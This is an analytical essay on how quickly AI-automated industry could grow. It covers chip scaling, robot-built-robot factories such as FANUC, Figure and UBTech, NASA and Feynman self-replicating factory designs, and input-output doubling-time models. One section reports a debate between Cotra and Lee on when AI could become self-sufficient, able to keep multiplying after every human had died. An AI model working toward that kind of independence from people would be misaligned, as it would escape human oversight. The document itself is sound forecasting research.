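If chip designs stopped improving, computing capacity would grow only as fast as the number of chips. It would then double every 16 months instead of every nine, based on the spending trend, or every 11 or 12 months, based on the growth in packaged wafers in 2025.

Both figures assume that investors would keep increasing their spending even if each year's chips were no better than the last. Some would probably spend less, since part of the demand for new chips exists because they are better value than old ones. With frozen designs, the industry would still need engineers to equip new plants and maintain existing ones.

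If AI replaced the engineers, it would at first only have to match their present pace. Maintaining that pace requires research effort to grow by about 7 per cent a year, which would be easy for AI as long as its computing power grows much faster than that. Progress could then accelerate. If there were ten times as many effective researchers, transistor counts would initially double every 2.4 months, according to Bloom and colleagues' equation.

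That is shorter than the roughly three months a wafer of advanced chips spends in the factory, so engineers could not test one generation before they had to finish the next. Bloom and colleagues warn that suddenly doubling research might less than double progress, because researchers would duplicate one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up research most where reasoning and simulation are enough, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. Chip design mostly needs reasoning and simulation, while developing a new manufacturing process takes many experiments with real wafers.

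A more modest assumption is that AI engineers would double the rate at which performance per dollar improves. The table shows how quickly the computing power sold each year would double:

| Pace of engineering | Spending grows 1.7-fold a year | Spending stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Designs frozen | 16 months | no growth |
| Present pace | 9 months | 21 months |
| Twice the present pace | 6 months | 10 months |

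If engineering advanced twice as fast as it does now, sales of computing power would grow nearly as fast on a constant budget as they do today on a rapidly growing one. The budget would still have to pay for all the work people do in mines, chip plants and power stations, because none of that work disappears when AI takes over the design.

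## Factory cases: where people still work

Factory machines mostly move and assemble parts, because that work repeats the same motions thousands of times. People still do much of the setup, inspection and repair, and they build the factories. A plant where robots assemble robots can therefore still depend on human staff, even if the company's publicity doesn't mention them.

### FANUC, where robots assemble robots

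The oldest well-known case is FANUC, a Japanese maker of robotic arms and machine tools. According to FANUC's *Integrated Report 2024*, in 1980 the company began machining parts at night with nobody present. By 2002 it was using robots to load and unload groups of machine tools, called cells, which could run unattended for 720 hours (30 days).

FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes 13 such cells at a plant that opened in 2018. Robots pick raw parts out of bins, load them into the machine tools, then remove sharp edges and wash them. If a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again instead of stopping. A conveyor takes the finished parts to the factory next door, where other robots assemble them into robotic arms. At another machining plant, FANUC has also automated some of the setup, such as changing the jaws that hold a part in a lathe. But the company still finds it hard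 to automate visual inspection and screw inspection, and it monitors the temperature at Tsukuba partly to protect workers from heatstroke.

FANUC exaggerated when it called its factories "fully automated" in *Global Automation Leader Fanuc Announces Production of 750,000th Robot*, a text it supplied to Packaging World. According to its company profile (FANUC, 2026), workers and robots together assemble the heavy units of its injection-moulding machines. Those machines make plastic parts for the robots, so even at FANUC, the process by which robots make more robots includes human work. Shinichi Tanzawa, the head of FANUC Europe, told Controls, Drives & Automation (*Leading by example*, 2021) that only a handful of people work at some of the plants, and that most of the factory staff are engineers who get an alarm on their phones when something goes wrong.

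Around 2021, FANUC was making about 8,000 robots a month, according to the IFR, the robot industry's trade federation. The group had about 8,300 employees, so it made about 12 robots per employee per year. Robots account for only about half of FANUC's sales, so 24 may be a fairer figure. Many of the employees work in research, sales or service rather than production.

Tanzawa put the number of robots in FANUC's own factories at more than 4,000. At 8,000 robots a month, the company could build that many in about two weeks. If making robots required only robots, their number could double about every eleven days. But each new robot also requires machine tools, buildings, metal, electronics and human work, and the robots on the assembly line are a small part of the total.

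FANUC has kept hiring as it has grown, despite its automation. From the year ending March 2017 to the year ending March 2024, its workforce grew by 48 per cent, from 6,738 to 9,970, and its sales in yen also grew by 48 per cent. The yen weakened over that period, which raised the yen value of foreign sales, so output per employee may have fallen. The comparison depends on the years chosen, because demand for factory equipment swings widely, but starting in 2015 would make it less favourable to FANUC.

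Some of those employees do repairs. FANUC promises to maintain its machines for as long as customers use them, so it runs more than 280 service locations and keeps over 3 million spare parts in stock.

Newer robots may need less supervision. At a Yaskawa factory in Kitakyushu that reached full operation in July 2026, AI-equipped robots assemble robots of the same kind. According to Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots*, the robots try again when they fail to fasten a screw, which has raised their success rate from 99 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. If each robot contained 100 screws and a person had to deal with every failure, 63 per cent of the robots would need a person's attention at the lower rate and about 10 per cent at the higher rate.

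### Humanoid plants

Humanoid makers publish more about their output than about their staff. The American company Figure planned a plant that could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, according to its *BotQ*. In April 2026 Figure said the plant had gone from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, and had delivered over 350. The company celebrated its 1,000th robot on 23 July, AlgeriaTech reported, so it had built about 650 in three months.

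If the plant had built one robot an hour around the clock, it would have made about 2,000 over the same period. The claimed speed is believable if the plant ran for 50 to 55 hours a week, but actual output was equivalent to about 2,600 robots a year, less than a quarter of the planned capacity. Even running nonstop, the plant would make only 8,760 robots a year at one an hour, which is still below the planned capacity.

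Figure lists over 150 workstations and more than 50 inspection points, but does not give the number of workers. A little over 80 per cent of the robots pass the final tests first time, so someone has to find and fix a fault in almost one in five. The company is also expanding its repair service for robots in use. It says finished robots go to research, data collection, housework trials and commercial projects, and does not mention using them to build more robots.

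The Chinese maker PrimeBOT expanded even faster. Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) reported that its daily assembly capacity rose from 10 robots to 240 in 37 days, a doubling every eight days. Growth that fast must come from equipment, parts and people from outside. Xinhua also reported that the company went from its 5,000th robot to its 10,000th in two weeks. At 240 a day it could have assembled only 3,360 in that time, so either capacity had risen further or some of the robots came from other lines.

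UBTech's claim that robots build robots at its Liuzhou plant comes from the company's own WeChat post, according to Kanchwala. The tasks UBTech has described for these robots are mostly moving and loading. At one robot every ten minutes, the plant would make 10,000 in about 1,700 hours, so one shift a day would be enough to reach its planned capacity. Sales are much lower. Gasgoo reports that UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids, the kind the plant mainly makes, in the first half of 2026. Without staff numbers from before and after the robots arrived, we can't tell whether they replaced any workers.

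Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, publicised "end-to-end operations" at a BMW plant, but BMW told Fortune (2025) that a single robot was doing one limited task there.

### Staff and parts for ten million humanoids

Denain and Rivière estimated how many people it would take to make 10 million humanoids a year, about 600 times the output of 2025. They started from Agility's factory, which covers 70,000 square feet and makes 150 to 500 robots a year, against a target of 10,000. They assumed the factory could reach 60 per cent of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the figure for cars in a car plant. Ten million robots would then require about 110 million square feet, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. At 2,000 builders per plant, that would take 40,000 construction workers.

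The estimate of the number of operators comes from other industries. Battery plants need about as many people to run them as to build them, and car plants need two to three times as many to run as to build. These ratios give 40,000 to 120,000 operators. The last two rows of the table are based on Agility's own plan for 500 staff.

| Basis of the estimate | Operators for 10 million humanoids a year | Robots per operator per year |
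|---|---|---|
| Battery plants | 40,000 | 250 |
| Car plants | 80,000 to 120,000 | 83 to 125 |
| Agility's plan, if it makes 10,000 robots a year | 500,000 | 20 |
| Agility's plan, if it makes 6,000 robots a year | 830,000 | 12 |

Denain and Rivière mention that Agility's plan would imply more workers, but they expect larger plants to need fewer people per robot. Labour per robot would have to fall to about a seventh of what Agility plans just to reach the top of their range. An ordinary learning curve could achieve this. If labour per robot fell by 21 per cent with each doubling of output, ten doublings would cut it by nine tenths. Their estimate is therefore possible, but it depends on a lot of learning that has not happened yet.

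Even 830,000 operators would be about half a per cent of the American workforce. Most of the jobs need no advanced skills, and companies could train people during the year or so it takes to build the plants. A shortage of operators is therefore unlikely to limit humanoid production, though the suppliers would need many more workers of their own.

Gears are a tighter limit. The robot in Denain and Rivière's parts list has six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal reducers, common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if no other customer got any. Other customers include the makers of robotic arms, so using all the gears for humanoids would cut off the supply of the robots that already work in factories.

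Production would reach the limit sooner if robots were more dexterous. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if the rest of the industry copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they need micrometre rather than nanometre precision and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 on present plans, and consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surged.

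### Electronics and chip plants

Electronics makers have automated assembly further than most other manufacturers. In 2024, the phone maker Xiaomi opened a plant in Beijing with a planned capacity of 10 million phones a year. Xiaomi says the plant can run around the clock without production workers, though this claim doesn't count the engineers who keep the production lines running.

Siemens has published more about its plant in Amberg, Bavaria, which makes industrial controllers. About 1,200 employees make roughly 17 million products a year. Siemens says that machines handle about three quarters of the process on their own, and that output has grown more than tenfold since 1989 with about the same number of staff. A worker places a bare circuit board at the start of the line, and after that people mostly program, monitor and repair the machines. Amberg is better evidence than FANUC that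 automation can raise output without more staff, at least within one plant, though its chips come from other factories.

People carry very little in a leading chip plant, because vehicles on overhead rails move sealed boxes of silicon wafers between machines and software routes them. TSMC still had more than 80,000 employees in 2024, when it shipped about 13 million wafers, or roughly 150 per employee. Much of their work is adjusting and repairing the machines and tracing the causes of defects. Lee suspects that the routine tasks in such plants are already automated, and that a plant needs a night shift mainly because machines break down at night.

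TSMC's plants in Arizona show how much building a chip plant depends on skilled people. Construction began in 2021, and the first plant was due to start production in 2024. In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, postponed production to 2025 because too few workers had the expertise to install the equipment. The company sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help, over the objections of local building unions. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that about half of the 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. Production began at the end of 2024, earlier than Liu had warned.

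TSMC's first Arizona plant took about three and a half years from groundbreaking to production. Its first plant in Japan, which makes older and simpler chips, took about two years and eight months. Skilled labour explains only part of the difference. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, also complained of slow permits in Arizona.

In 2024 TSMC expected its first three Arizona plants to create 6,000 permanent jobs and over 20,000 construction jobs. The planned investment was $65 billion, or about $11 million per permanent job, which is roughly 25 times the average capital per American worker. The staff of a finished chip plant are therefore a small part of its cost. A shortage of people who can install the machines slows the industry's growth by delaying new plants, though it doesn't affect the output of existing ones.

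### Cotra and Lee on AI without people

Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep multiplying after every human had died. In January 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that such AI might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten. In his debate with Cotra, Lee put the chance of this within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median forecast was fifty years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

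Self-sufficiency only requires a self-reproduction rate above zero, so a system that took 50 years to double would qualify. Self-sufficiency also depends on what people choose to build. AI might be capable of running a power plant but lack the robots to do it because human staff still do the work. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was capable of it.

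Lee's first argument is that robots need too much repair. A prototype humanoid might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and break down after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He also points to Starship's small delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still haven't, and suspects that maintenance costs were part of the reason. Cotra answers that robots would maintain the machines, including one another. Lee accepts that this could work if AI needed only a thousand robots, but he thinks AI would need the equivalent of tens of millions of people.

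Which side is right depends on how much work each repair takes. If a robot runs for 100 hours between breakdowns and another robot can fix it in ten, repairs use up a tenth of all robot work and the population can still grow. If the repair takes 100 hours, the robots have no time for other work. FANUC's arms are reliable enough to work unattended for a month, which shows that the problem is solvable for robots bolted to a factory floor. Figure's humanoids are far less mature, and at both companies human engineers deal with the faults.

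Lee and Cotra also disagree about hands. Lee considers the human hand remarkably sensitive and precise, and says a robot can dance more easily than it can pick up something fragile without crushing it. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware, as self-driving cars were. She wants to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, because that would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with, for example, bigger knobs.

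The factory cases partly support Cotra on this point. FANUC's robots switch between simple hands with different fingertips, magnets and suction cups, depending on the part. Yaskawa's robots got better at fastening screws by retrying, not by having more delicate fingers. But a repair crew in a crawl space can't arrange the work to suit a robot the way a factory can.

Such places are central to Lee's third argument. Miners, loggers and the people who climb telephone poles to replace cables do small tasks scattered all over the world, so no small group could do them all. Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled people could sustain a population of AI systems by wearing cameras and earpieces and following the AI's instructions. Lee thought it would take tens of millions. He expects specialised machines to leave people the last few per cent of each job, such as bringing a box of parts to a robot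 that can't walk. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these tasks at about the same time, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays from the same broad training.

At Amberg, a person puts the circuit board on the line, which is exactly the kind of job Lee describes. At Liuzhou, humanoids have begun to do such jobs. This supports Cotra's view, but only modestly until UBTech shows that the robots do them without much help. A factory is also one of the easiest places to replace such workers, because many of the small tasks are under one roof. FANUC's 280 service locations are closer to the problem Lee has in mind.

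Lee's last argument concerns unwritten knowledge, such as the machine settings that only certain technicians in Taiwan know. Cotra replies that AI companies would have good reason to train their systems on this knowledge before anyone disappeared, because automating the technicians' work would be profitable. Cotra adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee wonders how profitable automation would be, since replacing the staff might not make a chip plant run any faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more plants, which demand for AI chips already justifies.

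TSMC's experience in Arizona partly supports both Lee and Cotra. The company had written procedures and bought the same machines it uses in Taiwan, yet it still had to send more than a thousand people. That fits Lee's view that the knowledge is hard to write down. But once those people had arrived, the transfer took only a few years, and in October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business said that early yields, the share of chips that work, were slightly higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. The case also favours Cotra's view of where the profit lies, because the new plant lacked skilled workers. We can't infer from it how long an AI would need if there were no experts left to ask.

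The factories support Lee's account of where people remain, but not his dates. FANUC went from unattended nights to unattended months in 22 years, and more than two decades later it still needs people for inspection and repair. If progress continued at that pace, Lee's 50 years would look reasonable. However, most of that history involved robots that followed fixed programs, while Cotra's forecast assumes that AI will become much more general. She also considers it possible that very intelligent AI could bypass today's factories by designing tiny self-copying machines that are closer to bacteria than to robots. Lee thinks this would take decades.

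Lee and Cotra roughly agree on what to watch over the next few years. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. By that test, the humanoid boom should already have made him less confident, even though people built those robots. Cotra would track how many people the AI supply chain still needs, which she guesses is now tens of millions. That number is harder to obtain, but a factory could not improve it just by hiring more people to build humanoids.

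## Engineering designs for machines that build machines

In the late 1940s John von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a sea of spare parts. It would follow instructions on a tape to pick out the right parts and join them into a copy of itself, then copy the tape. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) faults this scheme because the machine is given its parts, which are already quite complicated. At the extreme, a robot that only had to plug a fuse into an otherwise finished robot could "reproduce" without making anything. FANUC's robots do far more than that, but they too depend on steel and chips from other companies.

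### Closure

A self-reproducing system's closure is the share of its parts and work that it supplies itself. The system needs closure in matter (making all its parts from the raw materials around it), energy (having enough power in the right form) and information (controlling every step without outside help). A factory could make all its own parts and power and still depend on people to steer its robots from another continent.

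A factory that copies itself must be able to make every kind of part, and to make enough of each fast enough. If it can make only half the bearings for a copy in a year, it will take two years to copy itself, however quickly it makes everything else.

Engineers can supply a missing part by adding a machine that makes it, but that machine may contain parts that the factory can't make either. Suppose each missing part leads on average to r more. The total, including the original part, is then 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. The total is two parts if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. The world economy makes all its own machines, so the list must end somewhere, but NASA concluded that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient system could be.

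Chips, bearings and precision instruments are the hardest parts for a self-reproducing factory to make because, although they weigh little, they need equipment that makes hardly anything else. One furnace can supply the metal for beams, frames and gears, but a chip needs ultra-pure chemicals, a clean room and a lithography machine. The lithography machines for today's most advanced chips weigh well over 100 tonnes each. A small self-reproducing factory that made its own chips would use much of its capacity to copy the chip plant.

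### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. Mining robots would dig up soil, and a chemical plant would extract metals and silicon from it with hydrofluoric acid. A casting robot would make plaster moulds for the metal parts, lasers would trim them, and other robots would assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The first factory, or seed, would weigh 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried.

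The group assumed that the seed factory would copy itself in a year, then estimated how heavy each machine would have to be, which gave a total of 63 to 146 tonnes. The factory's mass is therefore consistent with the one-year replication time, but the study is not evidence that a real factory would copy itself that fast.

The doubling time depends on how the factories divide the work, even if the replication time is fixed. If every factory builds its own copy, their number doubles each working year. If they all work together on one copy at a time, each new factory can start helping sooner, and their number grows 2.72-fold a working year, doubling every 8.3 months. After ten working years there would be about 12,000 factories instead of 512. The group allowed two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar night,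 so both doubling times would be twice as long in calendar time.

The group calculated closure in materials by comparing the elements in the factory with those in lunar soil. American industry uses 84 chemical elements, some so rare on the Moon that a factory using all of them would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of new machinery. The group's design needs only 18 elements and 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. Copying the seed in a year would take 4,500 tonnes of soil, slightly more than the roughly 4,000 tonnes its two mining robots could deliver in that time. With all 84 elements, the mining robots alone would have to weigh about 330 tonnes, more than three times the weight of the whole seed.

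Most of that effort would go into the last few per cent of closure. With every list of elements the group tried, 90 per cent closure took 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, and full closure took 10 to 1,000 times as much. The group therefore suggested it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth. Engineers call such imports vitamins, because a body also needs small amounts of substances it can't make. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had put them at 4 to 10 per cent, mainly electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, but the factories in those studies didn't have to copy themselves.

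Closure in parts was harder to establish. An appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* (LMF is the lunar manufacturing facility), estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts, so the casting robot would have to prepare a mould every 30 seconds. Checking that the factory could make every part would have taken tens of thousands of hours, so the group argued only that it could make the common types, such as bolts, shafts and pipes. Chip-making was the least certain. The appendix allows 7 tonnes for the equipment, while the study's main table allows 3.

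Other engineers expected faster copying. The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a 37-tonne lunar installation whose machine shop would copy the main equipment in 90 days. The design assumes a chemical plant that processes at least 40 times its own mass each year. Nobody has built either factory, so the fourfold difference in copying time reflects the designers' assumptions.

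### When imports run short

A system with high closure can grow exponentially for a while, until it needs more imports than anyone can supply. Suppose a machine weighs 100 tonnes and builds one copy of itself a year, but 5 per cent of each copy must be imported. Suppliers can deliver at most 500 tonnes of these imports a year, enough for 100 new machines.

| Years | Machines with unlimited imports | Machines with 500 tonnes of imports a year |
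|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 128 |
| 8 | 256 | 228 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 428 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,428 |

The limit has no effect for the first seven years. After that the stock grows by 100 machines a year, and by the twentieth year its growth rate has fallen from 100 per cent to 7.5 per cent. If machines lasted 20 years and their imported parts wore out with them, the stock would never rise above 2,000, because at that size all the imports would go into replacements.

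Raising closure from 95 to 99 per cent would let the same imports support five times as much production, but the machines would reach the new limit after little more than two further doublings. Only full closure removes the limit. With anything less, imports growing by 5 per cent a year would eventually hold the system to 5 per cent growth, even if its machines could double annually. Support that only adds to what the machines can make by themselves does not limit growth in this way, because fast-reproducing machines outgrow it.

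Human labour can be an import of this kind, and its effect depends on what people do. Suppose 10,000 workers are available. If they assemble new machines and each machine takes ten person-years, the stock can grow by 1,000 machines a year. If each machine instead needs a crew of ten for as long as it runs, at most 1,000 machines can run at once. Repair work limits the number of machines in the same way, which is why it matters so much in the debate between Cotra and Lee.

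### Starting with less than a whole factory

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello et al., 2016) proposes building up a self-reproducing factory on the Moon in stages instead of sending a complete one. The first shipment would be 7.7 tonnes of robots, 3D printers and refining equipment that couldn't copy themselves. They would make a cruder second generation, about 2.5 times as heavy because of its poor alloys, and later generations would improve until the sixth made everything it needed. In all, 12 to 41 tonnes would have to come from Earth.

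Electronics make up about 5 per cent of the listed mass of the first shipment. The third generation would make 90 per cent of its own electronics, the fourth 95, the fifth 99 and the sixth 100. If the lunar industry never made its own chips, the mass it had to import would grow exponentially with the rest of the industry, and within a few decades even chips would cost too much to launch.

The growth rate depends heavily on how fast the printers print. Metzger and colleagues assumed 0.5 kilograms an hour in their main case, while commercial printers at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. A 300-kilogram printer that made 0.1 kilograms an hour, and had power 70 per cent of the time, would need about six months to print its own mass. It would also have to print the refineries and excavators, so a generation could take as long as ten years. Casting parts in moulds would be faster than printing them.

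People on Earth would steer the robots at first, and the industry would need more of these operators as it grew, until the robots could work alone. The low launch mass doesn't reflect the cost of the operators or of developing the technology. In one set of simulations, the launch mass was about 12 tonnes if robots assembled machines three times as fast as expected, and about 83 tonnes if they worked at a third of the expected speed.

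The best-known attempt to build something similar is RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005. It prints many of its own plastic parts. People buy the motors, electronics and metal rods, then assemble and adjust the printer. *Feasibility*, another part of the lunar study, had proposed starting with assembly instead, using a robot that put together a copy of itself from finished parts. Later versions would make the parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally from ore.

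RepRap has low closure by any measure that counts assembly. If a printer needs three days to print the plastic for another one, printing speed alone would let the number of printers double every three days. But the number actually built depends on how many people want a printer and are willing to spend a weekend building it.

### Feynman's machine shop

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Carl Feynman, 2024), an engineer's essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a much smaller system called the Autofac. It is a metal shed one metre across that weighs 50 kilograms and contains a small two-armed robot, a lathe, a milling machine and other tools. An AI in a distant data centre controls it. Given about 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other supplies, it would build another Autofac next to itself in about five weeks.

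Feynman estimated the labour needed to build an ordinary machine shop's machines by subtracting the cost of the steel from their price and treating the rest as wages. He concluded that one machinist would need about a year to build all the equipment in the shop, and a professional machinist agreed. A robot that never stops would work four times as many hours, but Feynman assumed it would be clumsy and take twice as long over everything, so it would need half a year. Making everything a fifth of the size would cut that to about five weeks.

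Treating the whole price of a machine tool except the steel as wages probably overestimates the work, because the price also includes profit and transport. But Feynman concedes that five weeks could be too short, because machine-tool makers may use specialised equipment that saves much labour and that the Autofac lacks.

Wear would barely slow the growth, because an Autofac that broke down after making seven copies would by then be one of 128.

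### Does smaller mean faster?

Shrinking the equipment affects the estimate more than any other step. If everything in the shop is a fifth as long, wide and tall but the cutting tool moves at the same speed, the tool removes 1/25 as much metal per minute, because each cut is a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep. A copy of the shop contains 1/125 as much metal, so the work takes a fifth of the time.

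This reasoning works for cutting, but not for every task. Feynman notes that electric motors have to be larger in proportion when the machines are smaller, and that ovens don't shrink well either. The number of parts also stays the same, so any step that takes a fixed time per part, such as planning how to clamp it, takes as long as before. If a share f of the original half-year doesn't get faster, the time for a copy is

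26 × (f + (1 − f)/5) weeks.

The doubling time is seven weeks if f is 10 per cent, ten weeks if it is 25 per cent and sixteen weeks if it is 50 per cent. At ten weeks per doubling, one Autofac would become about 32 in a year instead of 1,000.

Accuracy also limits how small the machines can be. A gap of 0.02 millimetres between two moving parts becomes 0.004 millimetres in the small version. Feynman chose a one-metre shed because anything smaller would need watchmakers' techniques.

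The equipment that supplies the Autofacs can't be made as small as they are. A small batch of molten steel cools too quickly, so Feynman guesses that a steel mill must melt at least a cubic metre at a time, enough for about 15,000 Autofacs. Power is a bigger problem. Each Autofac uses 3 kilowatts continuously, and Feynman wants groups of them to build wind turbines. Large turbines weigh roughly 100 kilograms per kilowatt of rated power, excluding foundations, and produce about a third of their rated power on average. One Autofac would therefore need about 900 kilograms of turbine, 18 times its own mass.

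A turbine tower takes much less work per kilogram than a lathe, but even if the Autofacs could make turbines ten times as fast per kilogram as they make themselves, building the power supply for each copy would add nine weeks and nearly triple the doubling time. Feynman hoped that very large turbines would be far more efficient, because he thought their power output rose with the fifth power of their height. A reader corrected the exponent to about 2.4, and Feynman accepted the correction. The material needed rises with nearly the third power of height, so larger turbines would produce less power per kilogram.

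### Objections from machinists and engineers

Several readers objected that measuring the Autofac's supplies by weight understates how much outside help it would need. By weight, the supplies are 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, including all the electronics. One reader argued that it would be better to measure the imports by their price or by the number of people who make them. The 2 per cent could then easily be the largest item, and the Autofac's closure would be much lower than 98 per cent.

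Other readers looked for things the design had left out. Modern shops cut steel with carbide tools, which the Autofac can't make. Feynman would use hardened steel instead. It wears out faster, but the machine can soften, reshape and harden it again. Another reader asked whether each generation would be less precise than the one before. Feynman replied that machinists solved that problem between 1750 and 1840 with methods such as lapping, in which they rub surfaces with abrasive powder until they are flat. Published designs are useful partly because critics can find what the designer forgot.

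It's much harder to judge from a design how often the machines would jam. One reader had worked for a company that tried for more than a decade to fully automate its machining. The reader described people changing worn cutting edges once or twice a shift and sometimes clearing tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes, though the automated machines still produced more than manual ones. The reader thought the Autofac was possible but would take 100 to 1,000 years of work by excellent engineers, and that it would need further equipment beyond the metalworking machines to make wire, plastics and circuit boards.

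When an Autofac has a problem it can't solve, it sends the problem to a person, and the answer goes to all the other Autofacs. At ten doublings a year, each machine would have to send a thousandth as many questions as the year before to keep the total number of questions constant. Feynman calls this "a hope and only a hope" and thinks the plan needs AI at or near human level.

The electronics would run short even if the questions stopped. Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic after three years, each with a one-kilogram package of imported parts that includes cameras, processors and motor controllers. The last doubling would need half a billion packages in five weeks, roughly four times the rate at which the world makes smartphones. Well before then, the number of Autofacs could grow only as fast as the factories that make their electronics, which still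 employ people.

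## National accounts: how fast a fully automated industry could double

Autofacs would run short of electronics because they could not make their own. A large industrial economy comes much closer to making everything it uses, and its national accounts record how much equipment it has and how much it produces in a year. From these, researchers can estimate how fast such an economy could copy itself if robots and computers did all the work.

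### Payback times

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought start by dividing the physical capital that American manufacturers own, about $5.4 trillion, by the value they add each year, about $2.6 trillion. (Their text mistakenly has billions instead of trillions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If manufacturers turned all the value they add into new factories and machines, they would double their capital in 2.1 years.

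If each new machine started work as soon as it was finished, the stock would grow at 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 per year, and double sooner, in 1.4 years. NASA's lunar factories multiplied faster for the same reason when they all worked on one copy at a time.

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that a robot able to do a worker's job would earn back its price in about five months. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* the payback time is six weeks, because the robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock. At $30 an hour, its labour would be worth about $260,000 a year.

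Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates both come to about a year after adjustments. The manufacturing estimate falls because they assume today's machines but unlimited AI planning and management. They think better organisation could make the average firm about three times as productive, and doubling the output of the same machines would be enough to cut the estimate from 2.1 years to about one. The robot estimate rises because a robot needs a factory to work in. A robot that pays for itself in five months produces 2.4 times its own price in a year. If its share of the building, tools and power supply costs 1.4 times as much as the robot, the whole set takes a year to pay for itself. They offer the result only as an order of magnitude, meaning about a year rather than a month or a decade.

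Payback times for single products can be misleadingly short. In one of Binder's later calculations, American steelworks make enough steel in 18 days to replace all the steel that went into them, directly or through suppliers. Machine-tool makers need 29 days to do the same with machine tools. But a steelworks also contains concrete, motors and cables, which other industries must make with their own capital. The whole economy in that calculation takes seven months to double, although no industry listed has a payback time of more than six weeks.

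The manufacturing ratio has a similar gap. It counts what factories own but leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply them.

### From one industry to 398

Binder fills that gap with the input-output tables that Leontief invented. In every industry, output first replaces the materials and services used up and the capital worn out. The rest goes into new capital, since nobody in this economy consumes anything.

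With only one industry, the accounts for each unit of output are

1 = a + δb + λb,

where a is the inputs used up, b the capital needed per unit of yearly output, δ the fraction of capital that wears out in a year, and λ the growth rate. Rearranging gives

λ = (1 − a)/b − δ.

Suppose inputs use up 0.5 of each unit of output, each unit of yearly output requires 0.6 units of capital, and 8 per cent of the capital wears out each year. If the workers are unpaid and supported from outside the industry, it grows at 0.5/0.6 − 0.08, or 0.75 per year. If the workers instead consume 0.3 of the industry's output, only 0.2 remains for machines and growth drops to 0.25 per year.

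If robots and computers replace the workers, the industry no longer has to set aside 0.3 of its output each year for labour, but it needs more capital. If it takes 15 cents of robots and computers to replace each dollar of yearly labour, the extra capital is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 of yearly output, which raises b from 0.6 to 0.645.

| Who does the work | Output left after inputs and workers' consumption | Capital per unit of yearly output | Growth per year | Doubling time |
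|---|---|---|---|---|
| People supported from outside | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 years |
| People supported by the industry | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.7 years |
| Robots and computers | 0.5 | 0.645 | 0.70 | 1.0 year |

Replacing the workers adds about a month to the industry's doubling time if the rest of the economy pays for their food and housing. If the industry pays for these itself, replacing the workers makes it grow almost three times as fast.

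With many industries, the same accounts become

x = Ax + Dx + λBx.

Here x lists the output of every industry, and A is the table of purchases used to calculate labour content. B gives the capital each industry needs per dollar of output, and D gives the capital it must replace. The goal is to find a mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate forever. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about tables of non-negative numbers, guarantees that only one rate, the von Neumann growth rate, allows this with every industry at a positive size.

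How fast an economy's stock of machines grows depends on how the machines are divided between industries. Suppose there are two industries, steel and machines. The steel industry needs $1 of installed machines for each dollar of steel it makes a year. The machine industry needs 50 cents of installed machines and uses up 50 cents of steel for each dollar of machines it makes a year. If nothing wears out and each industry holds half of the machines, the machine industry uses all the steel produced and the stock of machines grows at a rate of 1.0 per year. If the steel industry holds two thirds of the machines, half of its steel is surplus and the stock grows at only 0.67 per year until the mix changes.

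*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the method to American tables for 2017, which divide the economy into 398 industries. Official records of fixed assets supply the stock of buildings and equipment, about $27 trillion. The calculation adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, because private industry couldn't work without them. The fastest-growing mix looks very different from today's economy:

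| Industry | Share of output in 2017 | Share at the fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
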